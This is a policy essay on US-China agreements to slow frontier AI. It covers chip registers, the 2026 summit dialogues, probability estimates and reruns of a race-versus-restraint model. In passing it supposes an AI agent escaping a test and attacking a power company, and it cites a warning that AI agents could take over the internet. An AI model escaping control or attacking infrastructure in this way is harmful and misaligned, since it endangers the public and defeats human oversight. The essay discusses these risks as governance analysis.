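Under MAGIC, governments would first order cloud companies, which already track how much computing power their customers use, to block any training run above the limit. Member states would then check one another's enforcement, perhaps by inspecting data centres. In the longer term, they would keep a register of advanced chips and refuse to sell chips, chip designs or chipmaking equipment to countries that did not join or broke the rules.

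The first step covers only developers who rent chips. A company or an army with its own data centre could start a training run without renting any, so the agreement would depend on the chip register. If the register missed 1% of a million advanced chips, those 10,000 chips could exceed a training limit of 10^24 operations in about three days. With a limit of 10^27, they would need almost eight years. A higher limit is therefore much easier to verify, but it lets everyone build more dangerous systems.

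Better algorithms weaken any limit of this kind. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that took 1,000 chips running for a month to train would take about 31 chips five years later. The MAGIC proposal would address this by lowering the limit over time, but each reduction would bring more ordinary users under inspection and make cheating easier to hide. The consortium could also add to the problem, because if its methods for getting the same ability from a smaller model leaked, they would make the largest models stronger.

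A cheat could also use distributed training, which splits one run across many places. Fifty sites with 20 chips each would attract less attention than one site with 1,000. The chips would have to exchange results over slower connections, so the run would take longer or need more chips. A complete register would still show that somebody owned those chips, wherever they were. Distributed training therefore mainly weakens building inspections. Better algorithms are the more serious objection because they weaken chip counts too.

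Checking may also get harder over time. Most of the advanced chips in both countries now come from a few suppliers outside China, whose records could be used to build a register. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Once China makes most of its own chips, a register will need honest records from Chinese factories.

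### What the governments did in 2026

When President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, he and Xi Jinping agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, 2026). The two countries also launched a dialogue on AI, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described Chinese experts as cautiously optimistic about it. Fudan University (2026) said the visit had made the two governments' discussion of AI more pragmatic. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

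The next agreement came when Xi visited Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical. Each describes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due no later than November, and a direct channel for AI incidents. The White House calls it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Neither quoted passage mentions limits on development.

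If an American AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, for example, Washington could use the incident channel to explain that it had not ordered the attack. But Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) points out that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. According to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, and analysts valued the new working groups although the summit brought no major breakthrough.

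On 10 November Bessent went a little further, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This would achieve more than talks alone, because a developer that learns how to detect deception in its models can use the method immediately. But it would not oblige anyone to delay the release of a model that failed testing.

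Six days later the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. This closes part of the gap that would have let Chinese developers benefit from an American slowdown. The move came three days before Trump and Xi were to meet at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen.

At that summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. According to China's official account of their meeting, Trump also called for cooperation, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports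 that the account describes no specific safety mechanism the two leaders agreed on.

The day after the meeting, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA did not find this agreement in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account mentions human control but no limits on military systems. It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the whole operation. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that people must decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

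Trump sounded more willing after the summit than during it. He told a Fox News correspondent that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He then told reporters that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and repeated at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). The guardrails have not been published, so these remarks show only that he doesn't oppose all rules.

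The table separates three kinds of agreement that news reports often treat as one.

| Kind of agreement | What the two governments had done by late November 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| To talk | Launched a dialogue in May, put it in writing in September and agreed on an incident channel | A definition of an incident and of what each side must report |
| To share tests | Bessent said he expected an exchange of testing methods | A Chinese statement confirming it, and an actual exchange |
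| To slow down | Nothing public | A proposal from either government |

Trump and Xi planned to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They had already left decisions on the tariff cuts and the trade truce, which runs out on 10 January 2027, for that meeting. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that farm trade is easier to settle than AI or chips, and that both sides may prefer to start with something easy (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Easy deals can build trust, but they also let both presidents show results without addressing AI.

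### What each side says about slowing down

The strongest pressure for a slowdown has come from people who build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked leading companies to accept outside evaluators, democratic governments to set standards, and countries to eventually coordinate worldwide. He warned that unless researchers slowed down, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months.

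He wants China to cooperate because he thinks a worldwide slowdown can't work without it. But he would keep the chip restrictions and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". So he is asking Beijing to join a slowdown whose terms would keep China behind the United States.

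When a journalist asked about these calls on 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, in the Los Angeles Times' translation. *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, in the state newspaper Global Times, has a similar translation, in which he asks all parties to promote open and inclusive development together. The newspaper's editorial was blunter and called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook".

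Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, which follows a Bloomberg report, treats Guo's answer as a rejection of any slowdown and describes Beijing as unwilling to accept outside limits on development. Beijing probably does reject the terms on offer, but Guo was answering an essay that presented China as a threat, and the reported words don't address a slowdown that would bind both states equally. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would even look like for Beijing if Washington kept restricting China's computing power.

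Under MAGIC, a country that joined and kept the rules would be exempt from the chip export controls, which would give it a reason to join. Current American chip controls give China no such reason, because they apply whatever it does about safety. Washington could change that by offering chips in return for inspections, but Bessent said in Shenzhen week that the United States "must stay ahead", and he called American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

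Before Amodei's latest essay, Anthropic had suggested in June that laboratories slow down or pause, and that proposal also drew suspicion in China. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares only days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. A company with a commercial motive can still be right about the danger, but a proposal from a neutral scientific body or a government would be harder to dismiss as commercially motivated.

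### An estimate of the probability

Here, an agreed slowdown means that both governments limit how fast their developers make AI more capable, before either has TAI, and keep to the limit long enough for it to improve safety. This requires four steps. The figures in the table are judgements, and each assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government seriously seeks a mutual limit | 25% | 40% | 60% |
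| The PRC wants one too | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| They agree on terms, including inspections | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| The limit holds for long enough | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| **All four** | **1%** | **6%** | **18%** |
| **The last three, if the United States tries** | **5%** | **15%** | **29%** |

The first figure would be much lower if Trump were certain to be president until TAI arrives, but his term ends in January 2029 and many forecasts put TAI later than that. His party also lost heavily in the November midterm elections, after which the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She is one member of a large party, so the 40% estimate relies on the assumption that concern will spread.

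The second figure is above one half mainly because Xi has repeatedly called for human control. China also has a strategic reason to want a limit, since it would stop a richer rival from pulling further ahead. But a limit would also keep China in second place, and Chinese officials still describe development as the priority. The third figure is below one half because the two sides would have to agree on both inspections and chip controls, and each would have to let foreigners into its most valuable data centres. The last figure is higher because, if they managed that, both would have a strong interest in keeping the agreement, although better algorithms would still be a problem.

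Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can make an event look less likely than it is, if the estimator forgets that success at one step makes the next more likely. For example, a government that had spent years building inspection systems with a rival would be more likely than an average government to keep the resulting treaty. The figures above are meant to allow for this.

The first total, about 6% (range 1% to 18%), is the overall chance of an agreed slowdown. The second, about 15% (range 5% to 29%), is the chance if the United States seeks an agreement, so it is the right figure for deciding whether the United States should seek one. The first total is low in large part because the United States may never try, so it would be a mistake to use it as a reason not to try.

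Both totals include agreements milder than MAGIC, which requires both states to give up their national projects. If one in four successful slowdowns took the form of MAGIC, an American attempt would have about a 4% chance of producing it, well below the break-even in niplav's model. A milder agreement is more likely but worth less, so its break-even chance would be different.

Which column to use depends on when TAI arrives. If it arrives by 2028, the estimate should stay close to the low column, because the two governments have taken most of a year to agree on a dialogue and a hotline. If it arrives in the mid-2030s, the high column is reasonable, because that leaves time for two more American presidential elections and for engineers to test ways of counting chips.

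### What would change the estimate

Some events would change one step, and others would change several. The next table starts from the middle column and changes only the figures listed.

| Event | Figures changed | Chance of a slowdown | Chance if the United States tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6% | 15% |
| Beijing proposes a mutual limit on training | PRC's wish for one rises to 90% | 10% | 24% |
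| The two states successfully try out inspections of a few data centres | Terms 60%, holding 70% | 9% | 23% |
| An AI system causes a disaster that frightens both governments | US 70%, PRC 75%, terms 60% | 19% | 27% |
| A small, easily hidden group of chips trains a leading model | Holding 30% | 3% | 7% |
| The trade truce collapses, or a crisis begins over Taiwan | US 25%, PRC 30%, terms 30% | 1% | 5% |

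A disaster raises the first total most because it could change American policy as well as Chinese. It could instead lower it if each government blamed the other, which the incident channel might help prevent. A joint statement from Miami that repeated the September promises should hardly change anything. One that specified which incidents each side must report, or which models' test results they would exchange, would be modest evidence that the two governments can agree on details.

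## Running the estimate again with other inputs

niplav's formula favours racing by 0.03. Each variation below changes one input and leaves the rest at his mean estimates. He did not publish these variations or their results.

### Correcting the arrival dates

niplav's simulation picks the American and Chinese dates for transformative AI separately, so a one-year lead hardly affects the result. A reader suggested picking the American date first, then adding a year, give or take one, to get the Chinese date. niplav agreed that this was a much better way to model the race.

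If "give or take one" means a standard deviation of one year, the PRC is first only if it arrives more than one standard deviation early. That gives the United States an 84% chance of being first, instead of 53%.

```
EV(race)    = 0.841 x 0.855 + 0.159 x 0.640 = about 0.82
EV(no race) =                                 about 0.72
Advantage of racing =                         about 0.10
```

The correction triples racing's advantage. It also lowers the variance of the racing result from 0.123 to 0.080, because the American future, which is better understood, now occurs more often.

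The chance of winning depends on the size of the lead relative to the uncertainty about it. If the uncertainty is still a year, a six-month lead, about the middle of the range for mid-2026, gives the United States a 69% chance of winning and makes the value of racing 0.79. A two-year lead, the top of Astral Codex Ten's estimate, raises these to 98% and 0.85. Racing has a higher value than unilateral stopping in all these cases.

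The correction could also count against racing. When the two dates are 20 years apart, there is hardly a race, but the corrected dates are nearly always close. Roussel and colleagues find that states are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close, so the American p(doom) might be higher than 10%. Holding back becomes the better choice if that p(doom) is above about 22%, compared with 16% using the original dates.

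The corrected dates also make it harder to justify abandoning the race in order to promote MAGIC. If a failed attempt leaves the PRC to build TAI alone, the attempt now needs a 38% chance of success to be worthwhile, up from 12%. But if the United States can resume racing after a refusal, having lost two months of its lead, a 6% chance is enough. If it has lost six months, the attempt needs a 17% chance.

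### How careful the PRC would have to be

Holding back matches racing when the PRC's chance of survival, multiplied by the 0.85 that its future is worth, equals the value of racing.

```
Original dates:   p(doom) = 1 - 0.755 / 0.85 = about 11%
Corrected dates:  p(doom) = 1 - 0.821 / 0.85 = about 3%
```

A 3% risk is close to the 2% that niplav gives MAGIC, which would take 20 years longer and have no rival. If each doubling of alignment research cuts the risk by a fifth, then to reach 3% the PRC would need about 240 times as much research as it would do in a race. To reach 11%, it would need six times as much. The most optimistic of the three cases for Chinese effort reached 10%, which makes holding back worth 0.765. With the corrected dates, racing is still ahead. Even if the PRC posed no risk at all, holding back would be worth only 0.85.

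These results assume that an American winner is fairly safe. A reader who had built a similar model disagreed, arguing that racing is very bad for safety and that a PRC left alone might be safer than the United States in a race. That reader's model favored holding back, and only strained inputs reversed the result. Suppose the American p(doom) is 15% in a race and the PRC's is 10% without one, reversing the order of the original estimates. With the original dates, holding back scores 0.765 and racing 0.729. With the corrected dates, racing scores only slightly higher than holding back, 0.781 to 0.765.

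### The modeller's own beliefs

In reply to the same critic, niplav put his own p(doom) at about 60% overall, mostly from races, and about 45% without a race. He expects that keeping an AI's reasoning readable, restricting what it can do, and similar methods will remove some of the danger. He thinks the remaining danger lies in worlds where the obvious measures fail because the problem is hard.

He did not split these figures by who leads. The simplest way to use them is to apply 60% to any race, regardless of who wins, and 45% to the case where the PRC builds TAI alone.

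```
Average value if humanity survives a race
            = 0.841 x 0.95 + 0.159 x 0.80 = 0.926

EV(race)    = 0.40 x 0.926 = about 0.37
EV(no race) = 0.55 x 0.85  = about 0.47
```

Although the model favours racing, its creator's own beliefs imply that holding back is better, even after the dates are corrected in racing's favour.

He didn't give separate figures for American and Chinese winners, but that makes little difference. If the 60% combines 57% for an American winner and 76% for a Chinese one, racing is still worth about 0.37. What he meant by "no race" matters more. If he was thinking partly of worlds where both states agree to slow down, 45% is too low for the risk when the PRC builds TAI alone. Holding back would still be better than racing as long as that risk was below 56%.

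The 60% may also understate his p(doom) in a race, because it is his overall estimate and includes some futures without one. If he thinks a race is 80% likely, his p(doom) in a race must be about 64%, which lowers the value of racing to 0.34.

### The survival-ratio rule

P(doom) falls by a quarter in both of his pairs of figures, from 20% to 15% for the PRC and from 60% to 45% in his own view. The first reduction raises the chance of survival from 80% to 85%, a factor of 1.06, and the second raises it from 40% to 55%, a factor of 1.38. Since expected value is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of surviving, the comparison depends on the ratio of the survival chances and the ratio of the values of surviving.

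```
Holding back is better if

P(survival without a race)      V(surviving future after a race)
--------------------------  >   --------------------------------
  P(survival in a race)         V(surviving future without one)
```

Restraint is better when it raises the probability of survival by a larger factor than it lowers the value of surviving. Given niplav's own beliefs, it multiplies the probability of survival by 1.38 and divides the value by 1.09, so restraint is clearly better.

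On his published inputs, restraint doesn't raise the chance of survival. With the original dates, it is about 85% under either policy, because the safer American winner offsets the more dangerous Chinese one. With the corrected dates, it is 88% with a race and 85% without one. Accepting these inputs therefore means rejecting the usual objection to racing, which is that it makes catastrophe more likely overall.

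The next table shows how much a PRC-led future without a race must be worth for restraint to be better than racing, if the average future in which humanity survives a race is worth 100.

| p(doom) in a race | Minimum value if restraint cuts p(doom) by five points | Minimum value if restraint cuts p(doom) by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 97 |
| 20% | 94 | 94 |
| 40% | 92 | 86 |
| 60% | 89 | 73 |
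| 80% | 80 | 50 |
| 90% | 67 | 31 |

The same five-point cut in p(doom) is worth more to a pessimist because it increases a small chance of survival by a larger proportion. It raises the chance of survival from 90% to 95% if p(doom) is 10%, and from 10% to 15%, a 50% increase, if p(doom) is 90%. With niplav's values for the two futures, the cut offsets the difference in value between them only if p(doom) in a race is above about 44%. If someone is certain of doom under both policies, both are worth zero under the rule, so it can't be used to choose between them.

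Even with a high p(doom), racing can be better if a PRC-led future has a low enough value. If niplav's two values for such a future fall by half, to 0.40 after a race and 0.425 without one, racing beats restraint by 0.77 to 0.36 on his published risks and by 0.35 to 0.23 on his own beliefs. On his own beliefs, restraint would then be better only if a PRC building TAI alone had a p(doom) below 19%. So two people who both put p(doom) at 60% can disagree about racing because one of them expects a PRC-led future to be much worse.

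### Spending part of the lead

If the United States has the corrected one-year lead and spends six months of it on safety instead of stopping, while the PRC keeps racing, the American chance of reaching transformative AI first falls from 84% to 69%. On niplav's published inputs, this improves the expected outcome only if the six months cut p(doom) under an American win from 10% to about 5%. If p(doom) starts at 60% whoever wins, a cut to 58.6% is enough, because losing to an equally dangerous rival matters less when survival is already unlikely.

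A leader that waits six months might lose less than six months of its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's. If the leader halts, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to absorb as the gap closes. But the 12 months is an assumption, not a finding. Gan took both the six and the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then calculated that 81% of the follower's initial progress must come from the leader. In the same model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

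Gan also finds that some American safety rules could lower the risk from American systems while raising the risk for the world. This happens when the rules slow development mainly near the end, because a racing follower can then catch up when both states' systems are most dangerous. Spreading the delay over the whole period makes this less likely.

### What the extra years are worth

niplav's formula gives no weight to the four extra years that the PRC would take without a race. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 250 million in four years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks how long people alive today should be willing to wait for superintelligence that might save them. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

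He assumes that successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If the only choice is between launching immediately and never launching, launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than the current 40.

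If people can choose when to launch, each year of waiting costs the lives of about 2.5% of them but gives researchers time to lower the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times for different starting risks and rates of safety progress:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
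| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The best wait is longest when progress is neither very slow nor very fast. Very slow progress makes waiting pointless unless the danger is extreme, and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. Valuing each later year of life 3% less than the one before lengthens some of the waits in between. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, for example, the best wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years.

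In niplav's figures, the risk falls by a quarter over four years, or about 7% a year. At that rate, Bostrom's formula implies that waiting benefits people alive today only if the starting risk is above 25%. At niplav's published estimate of 20% for the PRC, they should not wait at all, but at his personal estimate of 60%, they should wait about 12 years. The formula doesn't include who builds superintelligence, so we can't use it to judge whether waiting is worth a change of leader.

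In the racing estimate, a four-year delay multiplies the value of holding back by about 0.905, because nearly a tenth of the people alive at the start would die before they could benefit. With niplav's published inputs, this lowers the value of holding back from 0.72 to 0.65. With his own beliefs, the value falls from 0.47 to 0.42, still above the 0.37 for racing. The loss is much smaller if TAI doesn't end ageing. If TAI added only 20 years to people's lives, a four-year delay would reduce their expected years by about 2%, provided p(doom) was 15% either way.

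For someone who also counts future generations, a four-year delay matters little, except for the chance that another disaster ends humanity in the meantime. At 0.2% a year, that chance is under 1%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk of waiting against the risk of launching, and was surprised how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish actors who want to survive should accept even larger risks. Sharing safety methods might then encourage some of them to launch sooner, so it would not always make the world safer.

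Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his analysis and says that it doesn't by itself support any policy. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nonetheless reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion, one defender of the paper argued that governments usually take an even narrower view, giving little weight to distant generations or to foreigners. That may describe how governments choose, but it gives no reason to ignore those people when judging whether a race is good for the world.

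Bostrom advises developers to reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before deploying it ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), because researchers learn most about safety when they can study the actual system. This conflicts with Gan's finding that late slowdowns can be dangerous when a rival is racing. A late pause needs either a long lead or a rival that pauses too, and Bostrom accepts that close competition leaves little room for such a pause.

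*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares the benefit and harm of waiting month by month. Another month of safety research reduces all the danger still ahead, but people are exposed to existing systems during that month. Gan assumes that research cuts later danger by 64% a year, or about 8% a month. A month would therefore lower a p(doom) of 75% to about 72%, and a p(doom) of 25% to about 23%. These figures leave out the risk from existing systems during the month. They also assume that development later resumes at its old pace, but a laboratory that keeps buying chips during a pause could go faster afterwards.

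### The variations together

The United States has an 84% chance of reaching TAI first in every row except those marked "original dates" and those with a different chance listed. Holding back means the United States stops and the PRC builds TAI alone.

| Change to the inputs | Racing | Holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, original dates | 0.755 | 0.723 | Racing, by 0.03 |
| Corrected dates | 0.821 | 0.723 | Racing, by 0.10 |
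| Six-month lead, 69% chance of arriving first | 0.789 | 0.723 | Racing, by 0.07 |
| PRC alone has a p(doom) of 11%, original dates | 0.755 | 0.757 | Equal |
| PRC alone has a p(doom) of 10% | 0.821 | 0.765 | Racing, by 0.06 |
| PRC alone has a p(doom) of 3% | 0.821 | 0.825 | Equal |
| US p(doom) in a race 15%, PRC alone 10% | 0.781 | 0.765 | Racing, by 0.02 |
| niplav's own beliefs, 60% and 45% | 0.371 | 0.468 | Holding back, by 0.10 |
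| PRC-led future worth half as much | 0.770 | 0.361 | Racing, by 0.41 |
| Own beliefs, and PRC-led future worth half as much | 0.345 | 0.234 | Racing, by 0.11 |
| Four years of deaths counted | 0.821 | 0.654 | Racing, by 0.17 |
| Own beliefs, and four years of deaths counted | 0.371 | 0.423 | Holding back, by 0.05 |

None of the rows includes war. If stopping carried a lower risk of war than racing, including it could lower the estimate for racing by 0.01 or 0.02. The row with risks of 15% and 10% would then be a tie, and the other rows would keep the same winners.

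### Faults in the method

niplav's simulation treats the difficulty of alignment as if it were unrelated in the two countries. One run can give the United States an easy problem and the PRC a nearly impossible one, although both would be trying to control similar machines. This doesn't bias his averages, because only one state builds TAI first in any run. It does matter once agreements enter the estimate, because a hard problem is likely to produce more warning signs, which could frighten both governments into slowing down.

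Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard, with a p(doom) of 90%, or easy, with a p(doom) of 2%, and a joint slowdown would halve the risk in either case. If the chance of a slowdown is 6% in both cases, the possibility of one adds 1.4 percentage points to the chance of survival. If the chance is 10% when alignment is hard and 2% when it is easy, the average is still 6%, but the gain is 2.3 points. An estimate that ignores this link between the difficulty of alignment and the chance of a slowdown therefore undervalues agreements to slow down.

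Another fault is that the estimate uses bell curves for the value of each future. The sceptic in niplav's dialogue prefers lognormal distributions, whose long upper tail means a few futures can be many times better than the typical one. Switching distributions wouldn't change the expected values if the means stayed the same. But someone who thinks in terms of typical outcomes would probably keep the medians instead, which would raise the expected values because a long upper tail pulls the mean above the median.

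Suppose, for instance, that niplav's values are medians and that the PRC-led futures are twice as uncertain as the US-led one, with spreads of 1 and 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. The mean value of a PRC-led future without a race rises from 0.85 to 1.40, while that of a US-led one rises only from 0.95 to 1.08. Holding back then has a higher expected value than racing, 1.19 compared with 0.98. This result comes entirely from greater uncertainty about Chinese rule, not from any evidence in its favour. A lognormal value also can't fall below zero, so it rules out futures worse than extinction, which some people fear most.

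Another complaint is false precision. One reader thought that so many arbitrary inputs showed it was futile to treat the question numerically. niplav replied that trying harder to estimate probably doesn't make people less accurate. He had defended another AI forecast on the same grounds, although its range covered 14 orders of magnitude. His reply is a good reason to make an estimate. The decimals let a reader check the arithmetic, but the guesses behind them are far too rough to separate 0.78 from 0.77.

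Even a rough expected-value estimate has an advantage over counting scenarios, because it gives each outcome a value as well as a probability. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Krishnan split five uncertainties, such as the difficulty of alignment and the speed of China's catch-up, into four levels each. That gave 1,024 possible worlds, and he had Anthropic's Claude choose how likely each was. He didn't claim that the results were accurate, only that they showed how easily the answer could change. Alexander replied that he learned nothing from a difference of 1.5% in such a simulation. He also raised a question that an expected-value estimate has to answer, which is whether a world where regulation slowed the United States by 1% or 2% counts as much as one where a lack of regulation let AI kill everyone.
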